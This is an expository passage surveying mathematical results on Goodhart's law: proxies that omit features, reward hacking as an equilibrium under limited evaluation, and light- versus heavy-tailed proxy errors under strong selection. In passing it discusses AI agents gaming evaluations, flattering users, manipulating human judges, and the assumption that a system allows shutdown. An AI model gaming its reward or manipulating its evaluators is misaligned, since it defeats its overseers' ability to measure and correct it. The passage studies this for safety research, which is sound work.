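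Compactness is too strong because it excludes any true utility function with a lower bound. Suppose true utility is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all states exactly as x + y does, so maximizing happiness still leads from (3, 3) to a worse state. But every feasible state has a true utility of at least 0, even if its features are arbitrarily low, so Compactness fails.

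Neth proposes two conditions to replace it:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state that maximizes true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum in the starting state, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state.

Maximizing the proxy brings all omitted features to their minimum, so Minimal Balance implies that the final state is not the best, and Actual Balance implies that it is worse than doing nothing. In the happiness example, Minimal Balance always holds. Actual Balance holds when starting from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2), because a state without beauty can have a true utility of up to 4.25.

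Minimal Balance can fail if increasing an omitted feature uses a lot of resources and adds little value. In another of Neth's examples, true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and the constraint is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20. If x can't fall below 0, true utility and the proxy both reach their maximum at x = 0 and y ≈ 3.58, so omitting x loses no true utility even though Compactness holds.

Given the result about omitted features, Actual Balance comes close to assuming that the proxy will fail. Its advantage is that people can debate it without knowing how the optimizer works, since they need only ask whether a world with a feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications and ignores their significance. Publishing many insignificant papers would probably be worse than the present if the department's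 papers are now reasonably significant, but this is less clear if its research is already poor.

### Measuring the loss

Neither condition determines how much value the proxy loses. With the bounded utility function above, true utility falls from 0.9975 at (3, 3) to 0.9859, and the best possible value is 0.9987. The proxy still fails, but the regret is only about 1% of the scale.

Neth defines two measures of the loss. Ideal proxy loss is the same as regret. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the state reached by optimizing the proxy. With true utility x + y, the ideal loss is 2.40 from any starting point. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

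Neth uses the ideal loss to decide whether to pay for measuring and maximizing true utility instead of maximizing the proxy. In the example, paying is better than maximizing the proxy if the cost is below 2.40. However, the best state is only 0.64 better than the starting state, (3, 3), so doing nothing is better than either option if the cost is above 0.64.

### Changing the proxy or stopping

Adding the missing feature to the proxy helps only if its weight is about right. The proxy 10x + y includes beauty (y) but gives happiness (x) ten times the weight. Maximizing it gives a true utility of 5.05, which is still 1.60 below the maximum. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) identifies a condition under which some proxies are catastrophic even though they depend on every feature, meaning that strong enough optimization brings true utility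 to its lowest level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider keeping the proxy incomplete but preventing the optimizer from changing the omitted features. If beauty must stay at 3, happiness can rise only to 3.58, and true utility rises with it to 6.58. But designers would have to protect features they may be unable to measure or even list.

Designers can also change the proxy as optimization proceeds. They first work out each feature's sensitivity, which is the increase in true utility from raising the feature slightly, divided by the resulting increase in cost. They then let the optimizer trade the most sensitive feature against the least sensitive one while the others stay fixed, and repeat with a new pair.

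Suppose true utility is x + y + z, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 24, and the starting state is (4, 2, 2), with a true utility of 8. Trading x against y raises true utility to 8.64. Trading x against z then raises it to 8.94, and trading y against z raises it to 8.98. Repeating these trades moves the state toward the best one, (3, 3, 3), which has a true utility of 9.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this method converges to the best state if Compactness holds, true utility is concave and the cost function is convex. Neth objects that the method requires designers to be able to measure every feature and its effect on true utility. If they could, they would have little need for a proxy.

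If the omitted features can't be held fixed, there is a weaker guarantee. True utility rises if designers put the most sensitive features in the proxy and update it before the world has changed much, provided the optimizer never wastes resources. If the optimizer can waste resources, it might destroy an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the best guarantee comes from switching the optimizer off immediately.

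Neth suggests maximizing the best available proxy, stopping when true utility starts to fall, and then looking for a better proxy. This requires someone to notice whether true utility is rising or falling, but not by how much. Karwowski and colleagues' early stopping method for reinforcement learning is similar, but it relies on a limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards.

On the path in the table, stopping on time gives a true utility of 6.58, 0.06 below the best. If people notice the decline only after beauty has fallen to 2, the whole gain is lost. Neth points out that such delays are likely when important features are hard to measure. True utility may also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, or start falling as soon as optimization begins. The method assumes that an AI system will let people switch it off.

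### Features that rise together

A commenter on the online essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model rules out improving all features at once. People who sleep on the floor for no reason can move to their beds and be better off in every way they care about. Efficient designs and negotiated settlements can also benefit everyone.

The model allows such gains while resources remain unused. For example, moving from (3, 3) to (3.32, 3.32) improves both happiness and beauty. These gains end when the resources run out, but an optimizer that keeps maximizing the proxy will go past that point.

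The objection is stronger when one feature depends on another. Suppose people can't be happy without some beauty, so x can't exceed 2y. The highest possible happiness is then 4, which requires a beauty of 2. Maximizing happiness now gives a true utility of 6 instead of 4.25, and the regret falls from 2.40 to 0.64. The proof that omitted features fall to their minimum no longer works, because lowering beauty can make a state infeasible.

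Economists call two tasks complements if effort on one makes further effort on the other easier, and substitutes if it makes further effort on the other harder (*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, 2026). An omitted feature is safer if it complements the features in the proxy, unless the optimizer finds a way to raise those features without raising the omitted one.

### Effort on unmeasured tasks

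In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when some tasks are easier to measure than others, incentives can draw workers' effort away from the harder ones to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this analysis to AI systems.

In their model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each. True utility is a weighted sum of these qualities, with a weight wᵢ for dimension i. An evaluation covers only some of the dimensions and gives each of them a positive weight rᵢ. The agent acts as if its own weights were

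- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured dimension, and
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives its behavior. Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimizer, this agent still gives some weight to what the evaluation misses.

The agent undervalues unmeasured dimensions more than any measured one, relative to their true weights. Wang and Huang proved that the agent never puts more effort into unmeasured dimensions than the best allocation would. If the agent's allocation and the best one both give every dimension some effort, the agent puts strictly less into the unmeasured dimensions and loses true utility.

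Without this last condition, true utility isn't always lower, though Wang and Huang state that it is. If an unmeasured dimension is worth very little, the best allocation may put nothing into it, and the agent may choose that same allocation. As with Minimal Balance, the omission lowers true utility only if the best outcome includes some of what the proxy leaves out.

The loss can also be small. Suppose there are two equally important dimensions, only one of which is measured, and quality is the square root of effort. If the evaluation gives the measured dimension its true weight and λ = 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort into that dimension and loses 5% of the best achievable true utility. At λ = 0.9, it loses 23%.

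The model can also help predict which measured qualities an agent will favor. If human raters overvalue pleasing answers relative to accurate ones, for instance, the agent will tend to flatter users. Wang and Huang propose ranking qualities by the ratio of the agent's weight to the true weight, which designers could estimate before deployment. This ranking matches the ranking by effort only if the qualities have equal true weights and similar returns to effort. An unimportant quality may have a high ratio and still receive little effort.

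Their second result concerns agents that use tools. They assume that each tool adds a dimension of quality, and that a fixed share of the pairs of tools each add another because the two tools must work together. The number of dimensions then grows with the square of the number of tools. If the number of dimensions evaluators can check grows more slowly than that, the share they cover approaches zero. If every pair interacts, for example, and evaluators can check ten dimensions per tool, they cover about 20% of the dimensions with 100 tools and 2% with 1,000.

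Wang and Huang's first result doesn't imply their conclusion that the distortion must grow as coverage falls. Suppose all dimensions matter equally, quality is again the square root of effort, and λ = 0.5. If the evaluation gives each measured dimension its true weight, the loss falls from 5% of the best achievable true utility at 20% coverage to 1% at 2% coverage, because the few measured dimensions draw little effort away from the rest. If the evaluation's total weight instead stays equal to the total true weight of all the dimensions, each measured dimension counts for more as coverage falls, and the loss rises from 29% to 73% over the same range.

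## Selecting hard on a noisy proxy: light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

A proxy that leaves out something valuable is systematically wrong, while other proxies are only noisy, like an exam mark that depends partly on luck. For a noisy proxy, we can treat the error X as random and independent of true utility V, and model optimization as keeping only the outcomes whose proxy score U = V + X is at least t. A higher t means harder optimization. How the expected V of these outcomes changes as t rises depends mainly on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

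### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. They call this shortfall disappointment. In their simplest example, three options are each worth 0, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is therefore the expected disappointment. With 30 such options, it is about 2.

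The expected disappointment is smaller when the options differ in value, because the best option then has the highest estimate more often. In a 2007 correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler fixed a simulation error that had understated the disappointment. When the three true values are 1 apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported.

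Disappointment is the error X of the chosen option, and it differs from regret. When all three options are worth 0, the expected disappointment is 0.85 but the regret is 0.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which combine it with prior knowledge about such options. Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* (2023) gives an example in which the quality of an intervention and the noise in its trial are both normal with a standard deviation of 1. The adjustment halves every score, so an intervention that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and the top-scoring intervention is still the best choice. With heavy-tailed errors, the adjustment can also change which intervention is the best choice.

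### Three kinds of error

Suppose V has a standard normal distribution, so its mean is 0 before selection. The table shows the expected V of the outcomes that score at least t, for three kinds of error:

- a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4
- an exponential error with rate 1, which exceeds x with probability e^(−x)
- a power-law error, which is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 1/x³.

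| Threshold t | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 4.05 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

With the normal error, expected V grows without limit as t increases. When V and X are independent and normal with mean 0, the expected V at a score of exactly u is u · Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is u/5 here. The values in the table are slightly above t/5 because the surviving outcomes score slightly more than t on average.

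With the exponential error, expected V levels off at 1. An outcome with true utility v below t passes the threshold with probability e^(−(t−v)), which equals e^(−t) · e^v. Selection therefore multiplies the density of V by e^v, apart from a constant factor. If V is standard normal, this gives a normal distribution with mean 1 and the same variance. Raising t changes only the constant factor.

With the power-law error, expected V rises at first and then falls back toward 0. An outcome with V = v passes with probability 1/(t−v)³, which is close to (1/t³) · (1 + 3v/t) when t is large. The effect of v on this probability shrinks as t grows, so expected V falls roughly as 3/t.

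The usual measures of accuracy rank these errors in the wrong order. The power-law error has the smallest variance (0.75), and its proxy has the highest correlation with V (0.76). The normal error has the largest variance, and its proxy has a correlation of only 0.45. But if the optimizer keeps only the top 1 in 1,000 outcomes, expected V is 1.51 with the normal error and 0.31 with the power-law error.

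A Bayesian chooser would therefore treat very high scores differently depending on the error distribution. With the power-law error, the chooser should prefer an outcome that scores 4 to one that scores 10, because the expected V is about 1.4 for the first and about 0.4 for the second.

### The less improbable way to a high score

An outcome can get a high score from a large error, high true utility, or a mixture of the two. Selecting for high scores mostly yields outcomes that got there in whichever of these ways is most likely.

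To reach a score of 10, an outcome with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10, while an outcome with V = 1 needs an error of only 9. With the normal error, the outcome with V = 1 is therefore 12 times as likely to reach that score. At a threshold of 20, the same unit of V makes an outcome about 140 times as likely to reach it. The advantage of a higher V keeps growing with the threshold, so it eventually outweighs the rarity of any particular value of V.

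With the exponential error, each extra unit of V always multiplies the probability of a large enough error by e ≈ 2.7. But V is normal, so each further unit is rarer than the last. The two effects balance at V = 1, whatever the threshold.

With the power-law error, one extra unit of V makes an error large enough to pass 3.4 times as likely at a threshold of 3, but only 1.37 times as likely at 10 and 1.03 times at 100. Moderate selection therefore raises V, while extreme selection hardly distinguishes between outcomes with high and low V, because both need a huge error to pass.

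The 2023 online essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes the same transition when the tails of both V and X fall roughly as e^(−x^c). If c is above 1, a high score most likely comes from a mixture of V and X. If c is below 1, nearly the whole score comes from one of them.

### Errors lighter than every exponential

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, who wrote the essay, proved general versions of these results in a follow-up and later included them as Theorems 5 and 6 in the 2024 paper with Adrià Garriga-Alonso.

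Theorem 6 covers light tails. It has three conditions:

- X and V are independent.
- The ratio P(X > t+1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.
- V has a finite mean and no upper bound.

Expected V then grows without limit as the threshold rises. The second condition means that, as errors get larger, an error one unit larger still becomes rarer by a factor that grows without limit. This holds for normal and bounded errors but not for exponential ones, where the factor is always e. The condition is therefore stricter than requiring a light tail, since exponential errors are light-tailed. It also excludes errors whose tail falls in large, widely spaced jumps.

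To prove the theorem, Kwa and colleagues pick any level c and compare outcomes with V below c to outcomes with V above c + 1. The first group needs errors greater than t − c to pass the threshold. The second group can pass with errors one unit smaller, and the ratio of its chance of passing to the first group's grows without bound as t increases. The second group may be very rare before selection, but its initial probability is fixed, so among outcomes that pass, it eventually outnumbers the first group by any factor. Independence ensures that selection can't lower the average V within the first group. Expected V therefore eventually exceeds c, and since c was arbitrary, it grows without bound.

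The theorem requires V to be unbounded, but not to have a heavier tail than X. It doesn't establish how hard one must select to reach a given level.

### Errors with a heavy tail

Theorem 5 gives the opposite result. Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic Goodhart when ever harder optimization leaves expected V no higher than with no optimization. They proved that this happens under four conditions:

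- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. If X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors, this means that P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p greater than 1, t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

The expected V of outcomes that score at least t then returns to E[V], its value before selection.

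The third condition contains a 2 because a large sum of two such errors usually comes from one huge error, and much more rarely from two fairly large ones. Either error can be the huge one, so the sum is about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a large value x. For exponential errors the ratio of these probabilities is 1 + x, which grows without limit, because a large total can be divided between the two errors in many ways. Power-law and log-normal errors are subexponential, as are errors with tails like e^(−√x). Some heavy-tailed distributions are not subexponential, but constructing one takes effort.

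The proof begins by asking how selection changes the distribution of V. An outcome with true utility v passes the threshold if its error is at least t − v. Selection therefore multiplies the density at v by a weight proportional to

Q(v) = P(X > t − v)/P(X > t),

which equals 1 at v = 0. The task is to show that these weights make no difference to the mean of V when t is large.

Kwa and colleagues divide the possible values of V into four regions, using a boundary h that grows much more slowly than t. For the power-law error above, h can be the square root of t, so h is 100 when t is 10,000.

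- **V below −h.** Such low values were already rare, and selection makes them rarer. Because V has a finite mean, they contribute almost nothing to it.
- **V between −h and h.** This region contains nearly all the probability of V. In the example, Q stays between 0.97 and 1.03, because an error above 9,900 is hardly more likely than one above 10,100. Selection therefore barely changes the shape of the distribution.
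- **V between h and t − h.** Here V falls well short of the threshold, so X must also be large. Two large values at once are far less likely than one huge error. Their combined probability is so low that it remains negligible even after multiplying by V, which can be almost as large as t.
- **V above t − h.** V now reaches the threshold almost on its own. These outcomes are extremely valuable, but V's tail is so much lighter than X's that they are too rare to affect the average.

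Only the second region matters in the limit, and V keeps its original distribution there. The same argument shows that the weights average to 1, so the expected V after selection approaches E[V].

### When true utility also has a heavy tail

The fourth condition requires V's tail to be more than slightly lighter than the error's. The table shows what happens for different power-law tails of V when the error again exceeds x with probability 1/x³.

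| Chance that V exceeds x | Share of top scorers with a high V | Expected V as t grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1/x⁵ | about 1/t² | returns to E[V] |
| 1/x⁴ | about 1/t | approaches E[V] + 4/3 |
| 1/x^3.5 | about 1/√t | grows without limit |
| 1/x³ | half | grows without limit |
| 1/x² | nearly all | grows without limit |

In the third row, nearly every top scorer scores high because of error, and the share with a high V shrinks towards zero. But each exception has a V of about t or more, so together they add at least about √t to the average. An optimizer that draws a single outcome would usually get an ordinary one, but its expected true utility would still rise because rare outcomes have a very high V. Theorem 5 rules this out by requiring the two exponents to differ by more than one.

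If V has a sufficiently heavier tail than X, we can swap their roles in Theorem 5. The expected error then returns to its starting value, and nearly all of any further increase in the score comes from V. If the tails are equally heavy, about half the top scorers have a huge V and about half have a huge error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the same case by examining the correlation between U and V among the top scorers. They found that the correlation approaches 1 if V has the heavier tail. If the error has the heavier tail, their formula gives a positive correlation when the exponents differ by less than one, although they state that the correlation is always negative in this case. In that range, a higher threshold still helps on average, because expected V grows without limit.

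### True utility with a maximum

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper appeared in October 2024, after the forum essays, but was written earlier. Google had delayed it over a mention of YouTube while one of them worked there. In their simplest cases, true utility is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its mean before selection is 0.5.

With an exponential error, expected V again reaches a plateau, at a height that depends on the average error. The plateau is at 0.90 when the average error is 0.1 and at 0.58 when it is 1. In the second case, even the strictest selection gains little.

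With a power-law error, expected V rises and then falls back to 0.5 as the threshold increases. During the fall, U and V are negatively correlated among the outcomes that pass the threshold. For example, when the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, errors above a given level average 1.5 times that level. At a threshold of 10, an outcome with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, so the average error among those that pass is 15. An outcome with V = 1 needs an error of at least 9, so the average is 13.5. Passing outcomes with V = 1 therefore have an average score of 14.5, compared with 15 for those with V = 0, even though they are better.

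El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough warning from this case. If the correlation between U and V is r before selection, they suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/r² − 1) of the options. That is nearly half of them at r = 0.9 and about 14% at r = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too cautious for normal errors, where stricter selection always raises expected V, even at a correlation of 0.45. A designer who knows only the correlation can't tell which case applies.

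The harm may also begin only when selection is very strict. In one example, V and the error both have power-law tails. The error has the heavier tail, but its standard deviation is only 1/256 of V's. The correlation turned negative only when the optimizer kept about the top 1 in 4 million.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had no theorem for log-normal errors. Their numerical calculations suggested that expected V rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, though they warn that the calculations may be unreliable. Theorem 5 implies that expected V must eventually return to 0.5, because a log-normal error is subexponential and V is bounded. But with the error El-Mhamdi and Hoang used, which has a standard deviation of 0.25, expected V falls to 0.55 only when fewer than 1 in 10⁹⁰ outcomes pass the threshold, and no real search is that selective. A heavy tail guarantees failure in the limit, but an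 optimizer may never get close to that limit, so a designer also needs to know how many candidates the optimizer will examine.

Kwa and colleagues' simulations show that with heavy-tailed errors, selecting harder can start to reduce V at a practical number of candidates. They repeatedly drew up to 65,536 candidates and kept the one with the highest U. The errors mostly had half the standard deviation of V. With normal errors, V rose steadily as the number of candidates grew. With log-normal errors or errors from Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails, V began to fall after roughly 100 to 1,000 candidates in five of six cases.

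### Where heavy tails could come from

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy-tailed errors are common when an algorithm changes the environment it operates in. They simulated a recommender system whose users gradually come to prefer what it shows them. The proxy was user satisfaction as predicted by a model that underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the proxy had a 0.8 correlation with true satisfaction. But the version with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version, a loss of 98%.

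The errors in this simulation looked heavy-tailed, but they were not independent of true satisfaction, so the theorems don't explain the result, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard it as strong evidence about real systems.

Human judgement could be another source. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers people who use an AI system to generate proposals for making AI safe, then keep those that human judges rate highest. V is a proposal's quality and X is the error in its rating. For this to select good proposals, X must be light-tailed if V is, and not much heavier-tailed than V if V is heavy-tailed. Nobody knows which kind of tail V has, so Thomas and Kwa recommend aiming for light-tailed errors.

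Averaging many independent ratings makes large errors rarer, but it doesn't make a power-law tail light, because one extremely high rating can still dominate the average. With ten ratings and the 1/x³ error, a very large error is about 100 times less likely in the average than in a single rating, but its probability still falls as 1/x³. Taking the median works better. With five judges, at least three must make a large error at once to produce a large error in the median, so its probability falls as 1/x⁹. That is still a power law, and it assumes the judges' errors are independent, which they aren't if the same persuasive proposal misleads all of them.

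### Is "catastrophic" the right word?

In the discussion of the essay, one reader objected to the term "catastrophic Goodhart" because expected V returns to its starting value under Theorem 5, which doesn't sound like a catastrophe. An AI company might take the theorem as reassurance that optimizing a flawed proxy at worst does no harm.

The theorem establishes that with independent errors, the optimizer wastes its effort and loses any gain it would have made by stopping earlier, but expected V can't end up below its starting value.

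The authors replied that they had borrowed "catastrophic" from "catastrophic forgetting", a machine learning term for a model losing its ability to do one task after training on another, and had not meant a global catastrophe. They agreed that the more important cases overall are probably those in which optimization pushes the world into a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. They had studied independent errors because it was less obvious that optimization could fail there too.

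They also questioned whether the starting point is harmless. A weak agent acting at random may do little damage, but if the starting distribution is an AI model before safety training, returning to its expected V means that the safety training achieved nothing. For a superintelligent system, they suggested, the starting distribution might be better understood as putting the world irreversibly into a random state, and an outcome no better than that would be a global catastrophe. How bad the limit in Theorem 5 is therefore depends on E[V] under the starting distribution, which the theorem does not specify.

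## Errors that depend on the true value

The results on light and heavy tails assume that the error X is independent of true utility V. This assumption keeps expected V from falling below its starting level. Without it, expected V can fall a long way, even when the errors are normally distributed.

Thomas and Kwa expect real errors to violate the assumption that X is independent of V. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* they note that complicated plans tend to have larger effects on the world, good or bad, and are also harder to evaluate. V and X would then both vary more among complicated plans than among simple ones. But some very good plans may be unusually easy to evaluate, such as formal proofs, which a computer can check.

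### Proxies in unfamiliar domains

In a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected to the independence assumption. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in familiar situations, and the usual worry is that it will stop doing so elsewhere. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world where lifelike models of people far outnumber real people. A smart judge normally forms a good opinion of a proposal for making AI safe, but may not if the proposal contains "superhumanly clever manipulation". Kosoy didn't expect such errors to behave at all like independent noise.

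The essay's defense of independence, given to another reader, was that it is a reasonable toy model. Some properties of a plan raise its rating and also make it better, such as a solution to a real safety problem. Others raise only the rating, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone. On this view, the properties behind the largest errors would be tricks, like getting the judge to type a huge number into the rating box, and would have little effect on V.

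This defense works if good and bad plans are equally likely to contain such tricks, but it fits Kosoy's examples less well. Filling a world with smiling models takes resources that people could have used, so whatever produces the high score also lowers V.

### Jointly normal value and error

Majka and El-Mhamdi studied errors that depend on the true value. Besides the benign, weak and strong cases described earlier, they define a "no Goodhart" case, in which expected V rises to its maximum and U and V stay correlated among the top scorers. In the benign case, expected V also rises to its maximum, but the correlation vanishes.

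Catastrophic Goodhart, as Kwa and colleagues call it, is usually a weak case in this scheme, because expected V returns to its starting value rather than falling to its minimum.

The simplest kind of dependence is a joint normal distribution. Let V and X have mean 0, variances a and b, and covariance c. For a high threshold t, the expected V of the outcomes above it is approximately

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) · t.

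The numerator is the covariance of V with the proxy score U, and the denominator is the variance of U, so the fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts V from U.

Suppose a = 4 and b = 1. With no covariance (c = 0), expected V is about 0.8t. With c = 1 it falls to 0.71t, because the proxy overrates good outcomes most, so error makes up more of a high score. With c = −1 it rises to t, because the proxy tends to underrate good outcomes, so an outcome needs a higher V to pass the threshold.

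All three cases are benign. With c = 0 and a threshold of 20, the selected outcomes have an average V of about 16, but the correlation between U and V among them is only about 0.2. The correlation is low because their scores all lie just above 20, and such small differences in score are poor predictors of differences in V.

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V has a larger variance than X, which guarantees a positive slope. Suppose instead that a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. The slope is then −0.25, and expected V falls without limit as the threshold rises, even though every distribution is normal. But designers would probably notice this problem, because U and V have a correlation of −0.35 even before selection. In a joint normal distribution, expected V is the same linear function of U everywhere, so designers can tell from a sample of ordinary outcomes whether strong selection will raise or lower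 V. A joint normal distribution therefore can't represent a proxy that works in familiar situations and fails in others.

### Heavy-tailed errors on nearly worthless outcomes

Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case has a heavy-tailed error. V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error tends to be larger when V is lower. We can generate such errors by drawing a second, independent exponential quantity E and setting

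X = (1 + E/V)^(1/k).

The chance that X exceeds x is then 1/x^k for any x above 1, which is the same power law as before when k = 3. Very large errors occur mostly when V is close to 0. For a high threshold t, nearly every outcome that passes has a very large error and almost no value, and the expected V of these outcomes is about 1/t^k. With k = 3 and a threshold of 100, expected V falls from 1 before selection to about one millionth. This is nearly the largest loss possible, because V can't go below 0.

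A lighter tail makes the decline faster. With k = 5, expected V at the same threshold is one ten-billionth. This reverses the usual pattern, in which heavier tails do more harm, because of how the error depends on V. Changing k only stretches or squeezes the scale of the errors, and the largest errors always belong to the outcomes with the highest E/V. With a lighter tail, fewer errors reach 100, so the same threshold selects outcomes with a more extreme E/V and hence a lower V.

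The difference disappears if we compare optimizers that keep the same share of outcomes. When selection is strict enough, expected V is about equal to that share for any k. For example, if an optimizer keeps the top one in ten billion outcomes, expected V is about one ten-billionth whether k is 3 or 5.

The largest errors could be harmless if they occurred on the best outcomes instead. If V is never negative, a proxy that overrates each outcome by V² has its largest errors on the best outcomes but still ranks all outcomes correctly.

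Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw on results like these in *Take Goodhart Seriously* to argue that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default under strong optimization. They reason that the gap between a proxy and its designers' intent is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. Because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, they call for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI systems.

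Majka and El-Mhamdi's example shows that true utility can fall to its minimum when the proxy's largest errors are on nearly worthless outcomes. Because the example assumes this pattern of errors, it doesn't establish that strong Goodhart is the default. How often the pattern occurs depends on the errors real proxies make. Maier and colleagues' claim about the breaking point has more support, because a proxy's average accuracy is a poor guide to its largest errors.

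### Light-tailed errors that fail

Majka and El-Mhamdi state in their abstract that when true utility and error both have light tails, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the effect. Their proof covers only joint normal distributions, and the general claim is false. A counterexample appears in the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which considers whether light-tailed errors might be safe without independence if they also average zero at every value of V.

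In the counterexample, V has a standard normal distribution. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. For all other outcomes, the proxy is exactly right. The discussion gives the limit of expected V as 0, its starting value, but a direct calculation gives 1:

- An outcome outside the noisy interval passes the threshold t only if V is at least t. The chance of this falls roughly as e^(−t²/2).
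- An outcome inside the interval with V = v needs an error of at least t − v, and the chance of this falls roughly as e^(−(t−v)²/8), which is much slower. At a threshold of 10, about 4 in 10 million outcomes pass because of noise, and about 8 in 10²⁴ pass because V is at least 10.
- Within the noisy interval, the advantage of a higher V grows without limit as the threshold rises, as it does with independent normal errors. The selected outcomes therefore concentrate at the top of the interval, V = 1.

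The table compares this case with an error that has the same normal distribution at every value of V.

| Threshold t | Expected V, same noise everywhere | Expected V, noise only between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 4.05 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 20.01 | 0.96 |

The main point of the counterexample still holds after the correction. Shrinking the error on the best outcomes turns an unlimited gain into a limited one, even though the proxy becomes more accurate on average and its correlation with V rises from 0.45 to 0.52. When the noise is the same everywhere, outcomes with a high V are selected partly because the proxy sometimes overrates them too. Once the proxy scores them exactly, an outcome worth 5 gets a score of 5 and ranks below an outcome worth 1 that the proxy overrates by 9.

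This happens only if the noise is large enough. If its standard deviation were below that of V (which is 1), sufficiently high scores would be more likely to come from high V than from noise, and expected V would again grow without limit.

Errors that average zero at every value of V can also make selection worse than a random choice. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical follow-up to the essay, constructs a case in which expected V falls without limit. In a simpler version, V is standard normal, and the proxy is exact when V is 0 or more. When V is negative, the error is either |V| + V² or −(|V| + V²), with equal probability. When the error is positive, the proxy score is V².

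Expected V falls from 0.51 at a threshold of 1 to −0.31 at 2, −2.35 at 4 and −3.28 at 9. A bad outcome can score 9 with a V of only −3 if the toss is favorable, whereas a good outcome must have a V of 9 to get the same score.

### Noise that is greatest where value is low

Gui and colleagues proved a general result for normally distributed errors whose spread depends on V. They assume that V is bounded, that the errors average zero, and that the spread varies continuously with V and is greatest at a single value. As the number of candidates in best-of-N grows, the expected V of the winner approaches that value. If that value is below the average V, best-of-N eventually does worse than picking a candidate at random.

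Suppose half of all outputs are good (V = 1) and have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The other half are worthless (V = 0) and have errors with a standard deviation of 2. To score t, a good output needs an error of t − 1 standard deviations, while a worthless one needs only t/2.

| Threshold t | Chance that a good output passes | Chance that a worthless output passes | Expected V of those that pass |
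|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 16% | 16% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 0.005 |

A higher true value reduces the error an output needs to reach the threshold by a fixed amount, while a wider error spread divides the number of standard deviations needed. The division has a larger effect when the threshold is high, so as the threshold rises, the noisier outputs eventually become more likely to reach it, however much higher the true values of the others are.

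The spread of errors can also be greatest for the worst outcomes when errors are proportional to the size of the true value. Suppose true values range from −2 to 1 and the proxy multiplies each one by 1 plus a normally distributed error. The spread is then twice as large for the worst outcome as for the best one. If the error for the worst outcome is −5, its score is −2 × (1 − 5) = 8. Because the worst outcome's scores have the largest spread, hard enough selection on the proxy leads to that outcome.

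Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N with up to 512 candidates, whose true values were spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. When the noise increased with V, the largest number of candidates gave the best result in all six settings. When the noise decreased with V, true value rose and then clearly fell as candidates were added in four of six settings. The largest fall was 1.94, which took the result below that of a random choice. In one of these four settings, the proxy still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

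### Checking where a proxy is noisy

Designers therefore need to know at which true values the error varies most, as well as how heavy its tail is. The pooled errors of all outcomes don't show where the variation is largest. In the example of good and worthless outputs, the pooled errors average zero and have a light tail, even though the errors vary about twice as much on worthless outputs as on good ones. A sample of a hundred outputs of each kind, grouped by true value, would be enough to show the difference.

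This check covers only the kinds of outcome in the sample. If the sample contains no manipulative proposals, for instance, the check can't show how widely the judges' errors vary on them.

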